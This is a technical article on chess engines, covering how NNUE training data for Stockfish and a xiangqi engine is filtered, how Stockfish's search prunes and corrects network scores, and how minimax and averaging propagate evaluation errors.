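Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, set out a filter of this type step by step for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They took positions from 44,000 games between masters and 30,000 between engines, and then made every legal move from each of them, good or bad. They kept a resulting position if it met three conditions:

- The side to move is not in check.

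- The static score, which the evaluator gives without looking ahead, is within 60 centipawns of the score from a quiescence search.

- The static score is within 70 centipawns of the score from a full search.

If a pawn can take a rook for nothing, the quiescence score may differ from the static score by 500 centipawns, and the position fails the second condition. The third condition detects threats that take longer to carry out, such as a knight move that will attack the king and a rook together.

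Tan and Watkinson Medina's network was about 100 Elo stronger than the evaluator it replaced, which only added up a fixed value for each piece on each square, and it won 65% of the games between them. Because this comparison measures the whole change from a simple table to a trained network, it does not show how much the filter contributed. They write that noisy positions can prevent training from converging and lead an engine to sacrifice pieces for no reason, but they give no results for a network trained without the filter. They chose the margins of 60 and 70 by testing, but did not publish those results either.

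### Lopsided and strange positions

Strong players rarely give away a queen, so their games contain few positions where one side is down a queen without compensation. A search reaches many such positions because it has to try bad moves in order to reject them. If the position is quiet once the opponent has taken the queen, the filter for captures does not keep it from the network, which has to evaluate it as lost.

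Tan and Watkinson Medina warn that an engine trained only on level positions would throw away two rooks and still score the position as equal. For example, suppose an evaluator adds w for each of its own rooks and subtracts w for each enemy rook. If both sides have the same number of rooks in every training position, the two terms cancel, and any value of w, including zero, fits the data equally well. A neural network is more flexible, but it couldn't learn what an extra rook is worth from such data either.

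The two-rook example is an illustration, not an experimental result. Tan and Watkinson Medina do not report training a network on level positions alone. They also do not test their advice that at least half of the positions should score between −100 and +100 and at least 40% should lie outside that range.

When Stockfish's developers built the small network for lopsided positions in January 2024, they trained it only on positions with a large difference in material. They then tested it in games where it evaluated every position, against a network of the same size trained on a standard dataset. It was 318 Elo weaker at 25,000 nodes per move, according to the developers' notes, which Bandihole (2024) reproduces in *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev*. That difference corresponds to an expected score of about 14%. The two datasets may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large strongly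 suggests that a network can be very poor at evaluating a common kind of position if its training left that kind out.

A test from 2022 comes nearer to the question of strange positions. In Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, the same for both sides. In double Fischer random chess, each side has its own order, which leads to arrangements that ordinary games almost never produce. The developers mixed a large amount of double Fischer random data into the last round of training, and compared the result with the previous network:

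| Starting position | Gain in fast games (Elo) | Gain in slower games (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | about 1 | about 3 |
| Fischer random | 29.8 ± 3.4 | 16.2 ± 2.5 |
| Double Fischer random | 55.3 ± 3.9 | 40.9 ± 3.0 |

The engine gained more when the starting position was less like ordinary chess. The old network had evidently been less reliable in such positions, though match results in ordinary chess had barely shown this. The developers also changed the training loss in the same update, but they attribute the gains in the two variants to the new data. The gains were smaller in slower games, perhaps because a deeper search made up for part of the old network's weakness, although strong engines also draw more often when they have more time.

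Random moves are another way to get unusual positions. McMonigle describes the common method of making about four random plies and then letting the engine play normally, which gives a mix of balanced and unbalanced positions. Stockfish's own generator also seemed to insert an occasional random move during the game, as jdart (2020) noted in *question about gensfen*. If the training target includes the game's result, a random move that throws away a won position gives the earlier positions in that game a misleading result, though their search scores are unaffected.

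Adding more randomness can make training positions less useful. McMonigle had heard that programmers of another engine, Koivisto, got poor results from positions that arose through random play. He thinks this is because alpha-beta rejects extremely lopsided positions almost immediately, so scoring them precisely helps the engine little. The sigmoid also makes precision matter less for such positions during training, because it shrinks the differences between very high scores.

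The training games don't need to be played strongly either. One programmer in *Generating your own datasets* (2023) recommends shuffled starting positions with 4 to 12 random moves, followed by quick, shallow games. He reports that going from 80 million to 800 million positions made his engine more than 100 Elo stronger. In the discussion that Kelsey started, another programmer, Jonathan Rosenthal, says there is direct evidence that better games do not always make better training data. As far as he knows, the only certainty is that more data tends to help.

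These methods add variety without targeting the positions the network misjudges. In 2021 Stockfish's developers apparently tried to target them. According to another participant in Apostol's discussion, the best recent networks had been trained on a mix of Leela's games and a dataset nicknamed "wrong", made up of positions where the static score did not match the score from a search. Tan and Watkinson Medina's third condition removes these same positions. This gets rid of hidden tactics, but it also discards quiet positions that the old evaluator misjudged, and a new network could learn a great deal from those. The participant gives no Elo figure for the "wrong" data, so its benefit is unclear.

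## How the search reaches great depth and checks the network's scores

The network still makes errors after training, so the quality of Stockfish's moves also depends on how the search uses the network's scores. The search skips most of the tree, often because of a network score, so one wrong score can make it miss many positions. The search also replaces or adjusts many scores before it uses them to choose a move.

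The constants in this section come from a 2025 version of Stockfish's search code unless another source is named. The developers retune them often, so Stockfish 19 probably uses somewhat different numbers. The constants are in the engine's internal units. By a rough estimate in the same code, about 356 units give a 50% chance of winning, which Stockfish now displays as an advantage of one pawn.

### One move from start to finish

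The search goes one ply deep, then two, then three, and so on until its time runs out. This method, called iterative deepening, repeats a lot of work, but each iteration produces information that speeds up the next.

Most of that information goes into the transposition table, a large store of earlier results. The search often meets the same position again, because different move orders can lead to it and each iteration revisits positions from the one before. For each stored position, the table keeps the search score, the depth of the search behind it, the best move and the network's original score. It also records whether the search score is exact or only an upper or lower limit. If the stored search was deep enough and its score is enough to decide the current search, the engine can reuse the result without searching again. Otherwise, it can still try the stored best move first. Stockfish's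 *Useful data* reports that shrinking the table from 64 MB to 1 MB weakened Stockfish 15.1 by 47.8 ± 8.8 Elo in tests.

Alpha-beta saves the most work when it tries the best move first. Stockfish starts with the move stored in its transposition table, then tries promising captures. It orders the remaining quiet moves by a running tally of how often each has worked elsewhere in the search, either overall or after the same earlier moves.

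The engine gives only the first move a full search. Suppose this move scores +30. For every other move, the engine sets alpha to 30 and beta to 31. A window this narrow allows the most pruning, but the search can only show whether the move beats 30. Most moves don't, but if one does, the engine searches it again with a wider window to find its score. This method is called principal variation search, after the principal variation, the line of best play that the engine currently expects.

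Each iteration as a whole also starts with a fairly narrow window, extending at least 5 units on either side of the average score from earlier iterations. If the result falls outside the window, the engine widens it and searches again. Stockfish also takes longer over a move when its score is falling or its preferred move keeps changing. A falling score alone can raise the target time by up to 68%. When time runs out, the engine plays the move the search has ranked first.

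### Null-move pruning, futility pruning and late move reductions

In the code, alpha always belongs to the side to move and beta to its opponent. Once a position scores beta or more, the engine can stop searching it and reject the opponent's move that led to it.

**Null-move pruning** lets the side to move pass. If the opponent gets two moves in a row and still cannot bring the score below beta, a real move would almost certainly hold it there too. The engine tries this only when the position already scores at least beta, and at shallow depths it demands a clear lead. It then searches the position after the pass to a reduced depth:

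```
R = (score − beta) / 232, at most 6
    + depth / 3
    + 5
```

The engine rounds each quotient down. With 12 plies left and a score 464 units above beta, R is 2 + 4 + 5 = 11, so the engine searches one ply instead of twelve.

The method fails in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move. Zugzwang is most common when few pieces remain, and Cafiero notes in *The horizon problem* that most engines don't use the null move in such positions or when the side to move is in check. Stockfish uses the null move only if the side to move has at least one piece besides its king and pawns. With 16 or more plies left, it also checks the result with a second search in which that side has to make a real move. According to *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, an anonymous collection of notes, the second search has no measurable effect on Elo, but without it the engine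 could miss some zugzwangs however deep it searched.

**Futility pruning** skips the search of a position if fewer than 14 plies remain and the score exceeds beta by a margin of about 110 units per ply, on the assumption that the lead will last. With three plies left, the margin is 330 units, so a score of 450 is enough when beta is 50. The margin shrinks when the side to move has improved its score since its last turn. A related rule skips quiet moves when the score is so far below alpha that they are unlikely to make up the difference.

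**Late move reductions** apply to moves that come later in the order. The engine searches them to a lower depth at first, and restores the full depth only if the result beats alpha. Leaving out adjustments for the type of node and the move's record, the reduction for a side whose score is improving is:

```
g(i)      = 23.08 × ln(i), rounded down
reduction = (g(d) × g(n) + 1393 − 66n) / 1024 plies
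```

Here d is the remaining depth and n is the move's place in the order. With 12 plies left, the engine searches the second move about 2.1 plies less deeply and the tenth about 3.7 plies less deeply. The reduction is larger where the engine expects to reject the opponent's last move, and more than two plies smaller along the current main line. According to the anonymous guide, between 88% and 97% of reduced searches confirm that the move is no improvement, depending on the type of node.

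Futility pruning relies on the network most directly, because the engine prunes on the basis of a single score. In null-move pruning, the engine uses the score to decide when to try a pass, then has to confirm the result with a search, although that search also ends in network scores. Late move reductions depend mainly on move order and the moves' past success. The network has a smaller influence there, though the engine does reduce more when a side's score has not improved since its last turn.

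The guide's rough success rates fit this ranking. It gives 94–95% for futility pruning and about 99.5% for null-move pruning, without explaining how its contributors measured them.

A wrong score affects one leaf in plain minimax, but under futility pruning it can make the engine skip everything below a node. Suppose White plays a bad move, Black has a strong reply, and the network overrates White's position after that reply by 400 units. The engine may then reject the reply without looking further, and White's bad move will seem playable. If the network overrates Black's position after a good White move, the engine may discard the good move.

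The next iteration often corrects such a mistake, because every node then has more depth left and the margin is larger. A lead of 400 units passes the test with three plies remaining, when the margin is 330, but fails with four, when the margin is 440, so the engine has to search the position.

### What a depth of 30 means

The developers counted how many nodes each version needed to reach a given depth from the starting position. The branching factor is the number b for which b multiplied by itself once per ply gives the node count:

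b = nodes^(1/depth)

Stockfish 18 needed 8,033,656 nodes to reach depth 30, so its branching factor was 8,033,656^(1/30) ≈ 1.70. Stockfish 9 needed about 208 million nodes, 26 times as many, and its branching factor was 1.89. The table gives node counts in millions.

| Version | Nodes to depth 30 | Branching factor at depth 30 | Nodes to depth 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 | 208 | 1.89 | 111,559 |
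| Stockfish 11 | 80 | 1.83 | 73,125 |
| Last version before the network | 41 | 1.79 | 23,521 |
| Stockfish 12 (first release with the network) | 41 | 1.79 | 21,079 |
| Stockfish 15 | 18 | 1.74 | 3,418 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 6 | 1.68 | 379 |
| Stockfish 18 | 8 | 1.70 | 433 |

Alpha-beta alone cannot explain these figures. If every position had only 20 legal moves, as the starting position does, minimax would reach 20³⁰ leaves at depth 30. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would still reach about 2 × 20¹⁵ leaves, or 6.6 × 10¹⁹, an effective branching factor of about 4.6. Stockfish 18 visited roughly eight trillion times fewer nodes. Nearly all of that difference comes from pruning and reductions that could, in principle, change the result.

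Switching to the network hardly changed the size of the tree at first. Stockfish needed about 41 million nodes to reach depth 30 both immediately before and immediately after the switch, and most of the later reduction came after Stockfish 14. A better evaluator probably made some of that reduction possible. According to the guide, the developers gradually raised the depth limit for futility pruning from 8 to 11 as the network improved, and by 2025 the limit was just under 14. However, the node counts come from a single position and fluctuate. A smaller tree also doesn't always mean a stronger engine, since Stockfish 18 is stronger than 17.1 but needed more nodes to reach depth 30.

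The node count grows more slowly at greater depths. Between depths 30 and 49, Stockfish 18's total node count rose by about 23% per iteration on average. Growth this slow would be impossible if each iteration added a ply to every line.

The reported depth counts iterations and, according to Stockfish's *General terms*, has no simple connection to the depth of the lines searched. At about 36 moves per ply, a full-width search, which examines every legal move at every ply, would use up eight million nodes before it finished its fifth ply. Stockfish at depth 30 has therefore followed some lines for 30 plies or more and dropped most others after a few. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the description of a processor benchmark built from Stockfish 15, distinguishes the nominal depth from the maximum depth reached.

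Extensions deepen some lines by adding plies to a promising move. Stockfish sometimes tests whether a position has only one good move by searching all the others to about half the usual depth. If they all score clearly worse, it extends the good move by one to three plies. This helps where a whole line depends on a single move. Stockfish can keep extending a line until it reaches twice the nominal depth.

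Stockfish's developers say in their FAQ that the engine discards more than 90% of moves. As a result, it can miss a short checkmate that plain minimax would find at a lower depth.

### Settling captures first

When the main search has no depth left, the quiescence search takes over. The side to move can accept the current position's score or try captures. A side in check cannot accept the score and must search for a move that gets out of check.

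Suppose that a line ends with level material and Black to move, but a black pawn attacks White's undefended rook. A score that counts only the material on the board is 0. Quiescence search corrects it as follows, in pawns from White's point of view:

```
Black accepts the position as it stands:         0
Black takes the rook, White has no recapture:   −5
value of the position: min(0, −5) =             −5
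```

The original score was wrong by a rook. The search returns −5, so White will avoid this line if it has a better one. If White could recapture the pawn, the search would go one ply deeper and return −4.

In the quiescence search, the engine skips captures that seem to lose too much material. It also uses the network's score to skip captures that would leave the side to move far below alpha even if it kept the captured piece. After the first two moves, it drops most of the remaining captures unless they give check, promote a pawn or recapture on the square of the previous move.

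Quiescence search cannot correct the network's score for a position that is already quiet. If the network overrates White's attack and neither side has a useful capture, the score goes up the tree unchanged. Quiescence search also misses quiet threats, which the main search has to find.

When a quiet position scores above beta, the engine returns the midpoint between the score and beta. With a beta of 100, a score of 600 becomes 350. Futility pruning shrinks the excess over beta by two thirds, so the earlier example's score of 450, with a beta of 50, becomes 183. The engine still rejects the opponent's last move, but it stores a less extreme value. This does not protect the main line, where a leaf's score normally falls between alpha and beta and passes up the tree unchanged.

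### Exact values and endgame tables

Some positions need no estimate. If the side to move has no legal moves, the game has ended in checkmate or a draw by stalemate. The search also recognizes draws by repetition and under the fifty-move rule. It scores draws as 0, plus or minus one unit in some cases.

The engine keeps the network's scores below the range it uses for proven wins, so no estimate, however high, can outrank a checkmate. One exact value can also override any number of estimates. If the network gives White a good score in a thousand lines, but Black has a forced mate in one of them, Black will choose that line and the search will score the position as a loss for White.

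Users can also install endgame tablebases. When a capture or pawn move leads to a position the tables cover, Stockfish can look up whether it is won, drawn or lost. It displays a table win as 200 pawns, minus 0.01 for each ply it takes to reach the table. A score of 199.50 means the engine has found a forced way to reach a won table position in 50 plies, or 25 moves.

The developers measured the benefit of the tables by playing the same version of Stockfish with and without them. In every game, each side had 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, and the tables covered positions with up to six pieces.

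| Version | Gain from endgame tables (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 | 15.8 ± 1.5 |
| Stockfish 12 | 7.2 ± 1.4 |
| Stockfish 13 | 11.1 ± 1.4 |
| Stockfish 14 | 7.3 ± 1.4 |
| Stockfish 15 | 2.7 ± 1.4 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 1.26 ± 1.46 |

From Stockfish 6 to Stockfish 11, the tables always added between 14 and 17 Elo. This gain fell by more than half in Stockfish 12, the first release with a network. For Stockfish 17.1, the developers played 50,000 games, and the version without tables won 13,671 and lost 13,853, a difference too small to show that the tables helped.

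The network and search together now seem to get nearly the same results in simple endings as an engine that can look up the answers in endgame tables. This is good evidence that their errors in such endings rarely change the result of a game, because perfect information would otherwise win more points. Part of the improvement may come from the tables, since the developers used them to relabel training data in December 2022. But the gain from looking up answers had already dropped to 2.7 Elo in Stockfish 15, which came out before then.

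Despite this result, the network's scores may still be inaccurate in these positions, since an engine can win a rook ending while misjudging how far ahead it is. The search may also make up for a poor score, as a test from Stockfish 10's time suggests. Six-piece tables were worth about 20 Elo in fast games but only 10.6 ± 2.3 with six times as much thinking time. In the same fast test, tables for up to four pieces added nothing, so even the handcrafted evaluator could handle the simplest endings with the help of the search.

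The two most recent tests are not quite comparable either. The developers kept the tables in memory for Stockfish 15 but on a fast disk for Stockfish 17.1, and the disk's slower access could hide a small benefit.

### Searching the best line again

If the network overrates a leaf in one iteration, the next iteration usually searches past it. Suppose the best line at depth 20 ends in a position scored at +150 whose true value is 0. At depth 21, the search scores the positions that follow it instead. If one of Black's replies leads to a position that the network scores correctly, Black can choose that reply, and the line's score drops to about 0. White's other moves then become competitive again.

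This works against the optimizer's curse, because the engine examines the highest-scoring line most closely. It searches that line first and reduces its depth less. If the line's score falls below the window, the engine searches again and allows more time.

With late move reductions, Stockfish also needs stronger evidence to accept a move than to reject it. If a reduced search finds that a late move is bad, the engine normally rejects it without searching deeper, but if the move looks good, the engine checks it at full depth. Stockfish should therefore miss good moves more often than it accepts bad ones.

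The protection is incomplete because a White move looks good whenever the search rejects all of Black's replies, and it may reject some of them after a very shallow search. The extra ply also helps only if the network scores the new positions more accurately than the old one. If the score is too high because of a feature that will still be there ten moves later, each iteration may confirm it.

### Learning from earlier misses

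Stockfish can also adjust the network's scores during a game, using a method called correction history. After searching from a position, it can compare the position's static score with the search result. If the network keeps overrating positions with the same pawn structure, for example, the engine lowers the network's score the next time that structure appears.

*@Discord guys* (Viz, 2024) credits the idea to the developer of the Caissa engine. Viz is Michael Chaly, who wrote Stockfish's version. At first, the correction depended only on the pawn structure and could shift a score by at most 32 units. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* records the first tests. The new version won 32,757 fast games, lost 32,299 and drew 63,616. In slower games it won 24,626, lost 24,178 and drew 48,618. The gains were about 1.2 and 1.6 Elo, each with an error of about 1 Elo.

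Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, added tables for other groups of pieces, following the engine Sirius. In the 2025 code, the correction for each position combines five entries, based on the pawns, the knights and bishops, White's non-pawn pieces, Black's non-pawn pieces, and the most recent moves. Together they can shift a score by up to 312 units, which is most of a pawn in the displayed score.

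The 2026 code of Stockfish updates each entry e as follows:

```
e ← e + u − e × |u| / 1024
```

The update u depends on how far the search result was from the static score. In the 2025 search code, it was:

```
u = (search result − static score) × depth / 8
```

The engine limited u to between −256 and 256, then multiplied it by a constant close to 1 for each table. A deeper search counts for more because its result is more reliable. Xu (2025) has since simplified the calculation of u without measurably weakening the engine (*Dev Builds » 20251101-1036*).

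Suppose all five entries start at 0, the network scores a position at 100, and an eight-ply search returns 60. Leaving out the constants, u is −40 and every entry becomes −40. The weighted sum of the entries gives a correction of about −12, so if the network scores a similar position at 100, the engine uses 88. If the search again returns 60, the error is only −28 because the engine compares the result with the corrected score. The entries fall to about −67, and the next similar position gets 80. After a third search with the same result, the correction would lower the score to about 74.

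The last term of the rule keeps the entries between −1024 and 1024 and gradually erases old information. Errors that are positive as often as negative largely cancel out and leave the entries near zero, so the tables mainly record errors that consistently have the same sign.

The engine makes no update if the side to move is in check or if the best move is a capture, since the static score would then be wrong for tactical reasons. Alpha-beta often finds only an upper or lower limit on a position's value, and the engine uses that limit only if it shows that the static score was too high or too low. For example, if the static score is 80 and the search finds that the value is at least 50, the engine makes no update, because the true value could be above or below 80.

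Stockfish also uses the corrections to judge where the network has been unreliable. When a correction is large in either direction, Stockfish reduces moves less, by about 0.4 plies for a correction of 100 units. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*, made a similar change to futility pruning, which now requires a wider margin when the correction is large. That change gained about 0.7 Elo in a fast test of 545,504 games. Both changes address the weakness of pruning by score, because the engine searches more where recent searches suggest that the score is wrong.

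FauziAkram (2025) made Stockfish about 1 Elo stronger in both fast and slower games by having it treat scores that were too high differently from scores that were too low (*Dev Builds » 20251005-0725*).

The benefit is much larger when many processor threads pool their results. In December 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (anematode, 2025) let threads share their correction tables, so that one thread could use the corrections another had recorded for the same pawn structure. In very fast games, this gained about 2 Elo with 8 threads and 11 Elo with 256. With 64 threads and a minute for each side, the gain was about 5 Elo. The network was the same in both versions, so the gains came from better use of the search's own results.

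Stockfish's developers say correction history and other search changes helped Stockfish 18 detect stalemates and score fortresses better, but they give no separate figures for these positions. Correction history can miss the network's errors because the search results it learns from consist mostly of scores from the same network. If the network overrates a position and every position the search can reach from it by two pawns, the search result will match the static score and the engine will record no error. It can detect the error only when the search reaches positions that the network does not overrate by the same amount, or a result that does not come from the network, such as a repetition or a stalemate.

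## What taking maxima and minima does to evaluation errors

The network gives some leaves the wrong score, and the backup rule determines which of those scores reach the root. The AlphaZero team argued that minimax carries the worst of these errors to the root. Whether it does depends on how many leaves would have to be wrong at once for an error to reach the root, and on whether the leaves' errors are independent.

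### AlphaZero's argument and its reception

The argument takes up one short paragraph in the 2017 preprint. Chess programs that used MCTS had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs, and neural networks had not matched handcrafted evaluators, yet AlphaZero combined MCTS with a neural network and beat Stockfish. Silver and colleagues suggested that the two work well together because averaging cancels much of the network's error, but they wrote only that MCTS "may allow" the combination to work.

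Their evidence was the playing strength of the whole program. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in the 100-game match, and it gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a 1,000-game match in the 2018 *Science* version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero won 155 of those games and lost 6. It also beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. The main text of that version suggests that the network helps by focusing the search on promising lines, and it omits the argument about errors. Stockfish still used its handcrafted evaluator in all these matches, so they are not evidence of what minimax does to a neural network's errors.

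Programmers of other engines were sceptical. In the thread *comparing minimax and averaging MCTS with alphabeta rollouts*, Shawul posted an early test in which averaging did far worse than minimax in his engine. Gary Linscott replied that the DeepMind passage didn't really have any justification, and Evert objected that backing up the largest score need not mean backing up the largest error. Michel suspected that minimax also averages in some way, because otherwise deeper searches would not give more reliable scores. Shawul disagreed, because the root receives the score of a single leaf. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave later trained evaluators with a minimax search and found it competitive with MCTS in multiple games (*Minimax Strikes Back*, 2020).

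*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, an AI alignment essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a related warning about maximising. It describes an agent that scores every possible plan with a grader and carries out the plan with the highest score. Some plans will get mistakenly high scores, and the agent will pick one of those. The essay attributes this to the exhaustive search for the highest score and does not propose averaging as a cure. No one seems to have defended in print the stronger view that only averaging makes it safe to search over learned scores, which leaves the milder claim from 2017 to test.

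### Four positions of equal value

Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. All four resulting positions are equally good. The evaluator adds an error to each score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The table shows the error in the root score under different rules. The spread is the standard deviation of that error.

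| Score at the root | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf, chosen in advance | 0 | 1.00s |
| Highest of the four | +1.03s | 0.70s |
| Minimax (higher of two minima) | −0.10s | 0.66s |
| Average of the four | 0 | 0.50s |

If White could choose freely among all four positions, White would get the highest of the four scores, and the optimizer's curse would return. But Black chooses the replies, which removes nearly all of the bias.

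The leaf with the highest score shares a parent with another leaf, which Black will prefer because it scores lower. The highest score therefore never reaches the root. Neither does the lowest, because White will avoid the move that leads to it. The root always gets one of the two middle scores, which lie on average 0.30s above and 0.30s below the true value. It gets the upper one if the two highest leaves share a parent, which happens in one of the three possible pairings, and the lower one in the other two. The average error is therefore (1/3)(0.30s) − (2/3)(0.30s) = −0.10s.

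So in this tree, minimax never carries the biggest error to the root. Michel and Shawul were both partly right. The root score copies one leaf's score, but the two players' opposing choices filter out the extremes, and the copied score is more reliable than the score of a leaf chosen in advance. The average is even more reliable, as Silver and colleagues would have expected.

In a tree closer to chess in width, with 30 moves and 30 replies to each, the typical minimax score is 1.18s too low for White, because Black has the last choice and can nearly always find a leaf that the evaluator underrates. This bias is large but very steady, with half of all errors between −1.29s and −1.06s. Since it is about the same for every move, it hardly changes how White's moves compare with each other.

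The bias varies if the moves allow different numbers of replies. A move that leaves Black only three replies gives Black fewer chances to find an underrated leaf, so it tends to score higher than a move that leaves thirty. In chess, it is often sensible to prefer moves that restrict the opponent. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) cites a strange result from Beal's work with Martin Smith, in which minimax search improved the evaluation even when the leaf scores were completely random. This preference for restrictive moves is probably the main reason.

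### When only one reply matters

Averaging works best when the leaves have equal values. In chess, a single reply often makes a move bad, and then the average can be badly wrong even if every score is correct.

Suppose White considers a move to which Black has 30 replies. On AlphaZero's scale, White stands at +0.1 after 29 of them, but the remaining reply wins a piece and leaves White at −0.9. A quieter alternative is worth +0.05 whatever Black does. Minimax assigns the first move −0.9, so White plays the alternative. The plain average for the first move is (29 × 0.1 − 0.9) / 30 = +0.067, which is higher than +0.05, so a player who used averages would choose the blunder. A better evaluator would not prevent this, because the scores are already right.

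AlphaZero avoids most of this problem because its search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest values (*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, 2023). Black's refutation of the risky move therefore gets more and more weight in the average. If each harmless reply gets one visit and the refutation gets the rest, the average falls to −0.61 after 100 visits and −0.87 after 1,000. A second visit to the refutation already brings the average below +0.05.

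With enough visits, AlphaZero's average therefore behaves much like a minimum in such positions. The average also cancels errors less effectively, because the visits go to whichever replies look best for Black, including those that the network overrates. If the network gives the refutation a low probability, the search can be slow to find it, and White's move looks fine until it does. Alpha-beta has a similar problem when it prunes the refutation.

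### How many errors it takes to hide a refutation

Suppose White has one sound move and 30 bad ones, each of which loses to exactly one reply. The evaluator overrates the position after a refutation in 1% of cases, by enough to make the bad move look better than the sound one, and these errors are independent. If Black has two refutations of each bad move, the evaluator has to overrate both positions before the move looks good. The chance that at least one bad move looks good is then:

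```
one refutation each:    1 − (1 − 0.01)^30    = 0.26
two refutations each:   1 − (1 − 0.01²)^30   = 0.003
```

If White has 30 bad moves, each with a single refutation that the evaluator has an independent 1% chance of misjudging, there is a 26% chance that at least one bad move looks good. This is an example of the optimizer's curse. A second refutation of each move cuts the risk to 0.3%, and a third cuts it to 0.003%. Minimax is therefore very vulnerable to the curse when Black has only one refutation of each bad move, but hardly vulnerable when Black has more.

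*Error propagation in game trees* (2006) extends this idea to deeper trees. A strategy for White chooses one move at each of White's turns and covers every possible reply by Black. If every leaf the strategy can lead to is good for White, the starting position is good for White too. Two strategies are leaf-disjoint if they share no leaves. The paper shows that the maximum number of leaf-disjoint strategies describes exactly how the quality of the root value depends on the quality of the leaf scores.

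The reason is easiest to see by counting. A leaf that is good for White counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. Where White is to move, the counts of the different moves add up, because White can fall back on another move if the evaluator misjudges one. Where Black is to move, only the smallest count matters, because Black needs only one reply that seems to work. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each:

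```
A: White then has 2 or 3 good continuations    smaller count: 2
B: White then has 1 or 4 good continuations    smaller count: 1
count at the root                              2 + 1 = 3
```

White has three leaf-disjoint strategies, so the evaluator must underrate at least three leaves before the search overlooks that White is doing well. In general, if White has m such strategies and each leaf goes wrong independently with a small probability p, the chance of a wrong result is roughly proportional to p^m. When White must find a series of only moves, m is 1, so a single error is enough to make the result wrong. Stockfish's extensions add depth when a position has just one good move, which is where m is lowest.

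The paper's analysis of games with dice partly supports averaging. A node that averages over dice rolls can add robustness, much as extra leaf-disjoint strategies do. But the average is the correct value of such a node, whereas in chess the players choose their moves, so averaging introduces its own error whenever the replies differ in quality.

Pruning errors do more harm among the opponent's replies than among the searching side's own moves. Lim and Lee (2006) prove in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search* that a search that wrongly prunes only its own side's moves can underrate a position but never overrate it, so a move it judges correctly never drops in the ranking. A search that wrongly prunes only the opponent's replies can overrate a position, and may rank even the worst move first.

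Lim and Lee also simulated a million random trees for each set-up, with five moves per position and three of them pruned at random. The search very rarely chose the fourth- or fifth-best move when they pruned the searching side's moves, but chose those moves much more often when they pruned the opponent's replies. A small preliminary experiment with a chess program suggested that an engine should prune its own moves more aggressively.

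### Minimax pathology

Chess programmers knew from experience that searching deeper produced better moves. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently tried to explain this with simple models of a game tree, but in their models deeper search made the evaluation worse. Researchers call this effect minimax pathology.

In Beal's model, every position has b possible moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The evaluator misjudges each leaf independently with a small probability p. Beal required the proportion of lost positions, k, to be the same at every level. A position is lost only if all b moves lead to positions won for the opponent, so k = (1 − k)^b.

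One ply of search can then go wrong in two main ways:

- **The position is lost.** Every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. If the evaluator misjudges any one of the b positions, the search believes it has found a winning move. The chance of this is about bp.

- **The position has exactly one winning move.** The search misses the win if the evaluator misjudges the position after that move, with probability p.

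If a position has two or more winning moves, the evaluator would have to make at least two errors together, which is rare enough to ignore. Weighting the cases by how often they occur gives the error rate after one ply, p′:

```
p′ ≈ k × bp + bk(1 − k)^(b−1) × p = p × bk / (1 − k)
```

The factor bk / (1 − k) is always greater than 1 in this model:

| Moves per position | Growth of the error rate per ply |
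|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 2.37 |
| 40 | 2.82 |

With 40 moves per position, an error rate of 0.01% at the leaves grows to about 0.6% after four plies. Minimax filters out most errors, but as the search deepens, the number of leaves grows faster than each error's chance of surviving falls. Lim and Lee show that a single random error gets through two plies with a probability of at most 1/b, where b is the number of moves per position. With 30 moves per position, at most one error in 900 should therefore survive four plies. But four plies lead to 810,000 leaves, and if the evaluator gets 1% of them wrong, the search has 8,100 errors to filter.

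Nau proved that deeper search gives worse evaluations in an infinite class of game trees, according to Beal. He also described a playable game, with a random starting position, in which a program with a reasonable evaluator played worse the deeper it searched. Judea Pearl's analysis in the same period suggested that a program could preserve the quality of its evaluations only by treating them as probabilities and multiplying them. This objection to minimax was more radical than the one in the AlphaZero paper, because it applied to any evaluator that made errors, whether handcrafted or learned.

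### Why chess seems to escape

Beal called his result disappointing and suspected that the model left out something important about real games. He listed six possible explanations and further developed the one about the values of neighbouring positions.

In the 1980 model, whether one position is won is independent of whether its neighbour is. Lim and Lee point out that in a deep tree of this kind, the result at the root is almost certain in advance unless the proportion of won leaves has one critical value. Beal's requirement that the proportion stay constant fixes it at that value. The model therefore describes a game in which a small change in the proportion would make the result almost certain, and in which a good position is no more likely than a bad one to have good positions below it. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* makes a similar criticism and builds trees in which each position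 passes its value to one of its successors and limits the values of the rest.

Chess is different because most moves don't change who is winning. If White is a rook up, White will usually still be winning after any of a dozen quiet moves. In 1982 Beal accounted for this by adding one assumption to his model, that in a fraction f of cases all the positions reached from the same parent have the same value. With 16 moves per position, the error rate then shrinks with depth once f exceeds about 0.3. By his formula, each ply multiplies the error rate by 2.24 when f is 0 and cuts it to about a seventh when f is 0.7.

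Beal then measured f in the king and pawn against king ending, where a computer can work out every result. With the pawn on the edge of the board, all the moves led to the same result in 17,773 positions and to different results in only 2,870. If the values had been independent, all the moves would have led to the same result in only about a quarter of positions. f was between 0.7 and 0.8, depending on the pawn's file, which is well above the threshold. However, this is one of the simplest endings in chess, and f may be lower in a sharp middlegame.

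Clustering helps because it gives the players more refutations. If White's move loses the game, Black usually has several winning replies, and the evaluator would have to misjudge all of them for the search to miss the mistake. The same effect cut the risk from 26% to 0.3%. Lim and Lee used another kind of tree with related values, in which every position gets a random number and a leaf's value is the average of the numbers along the path to it. Nau had already found in 1982 that such trees are not pathological.

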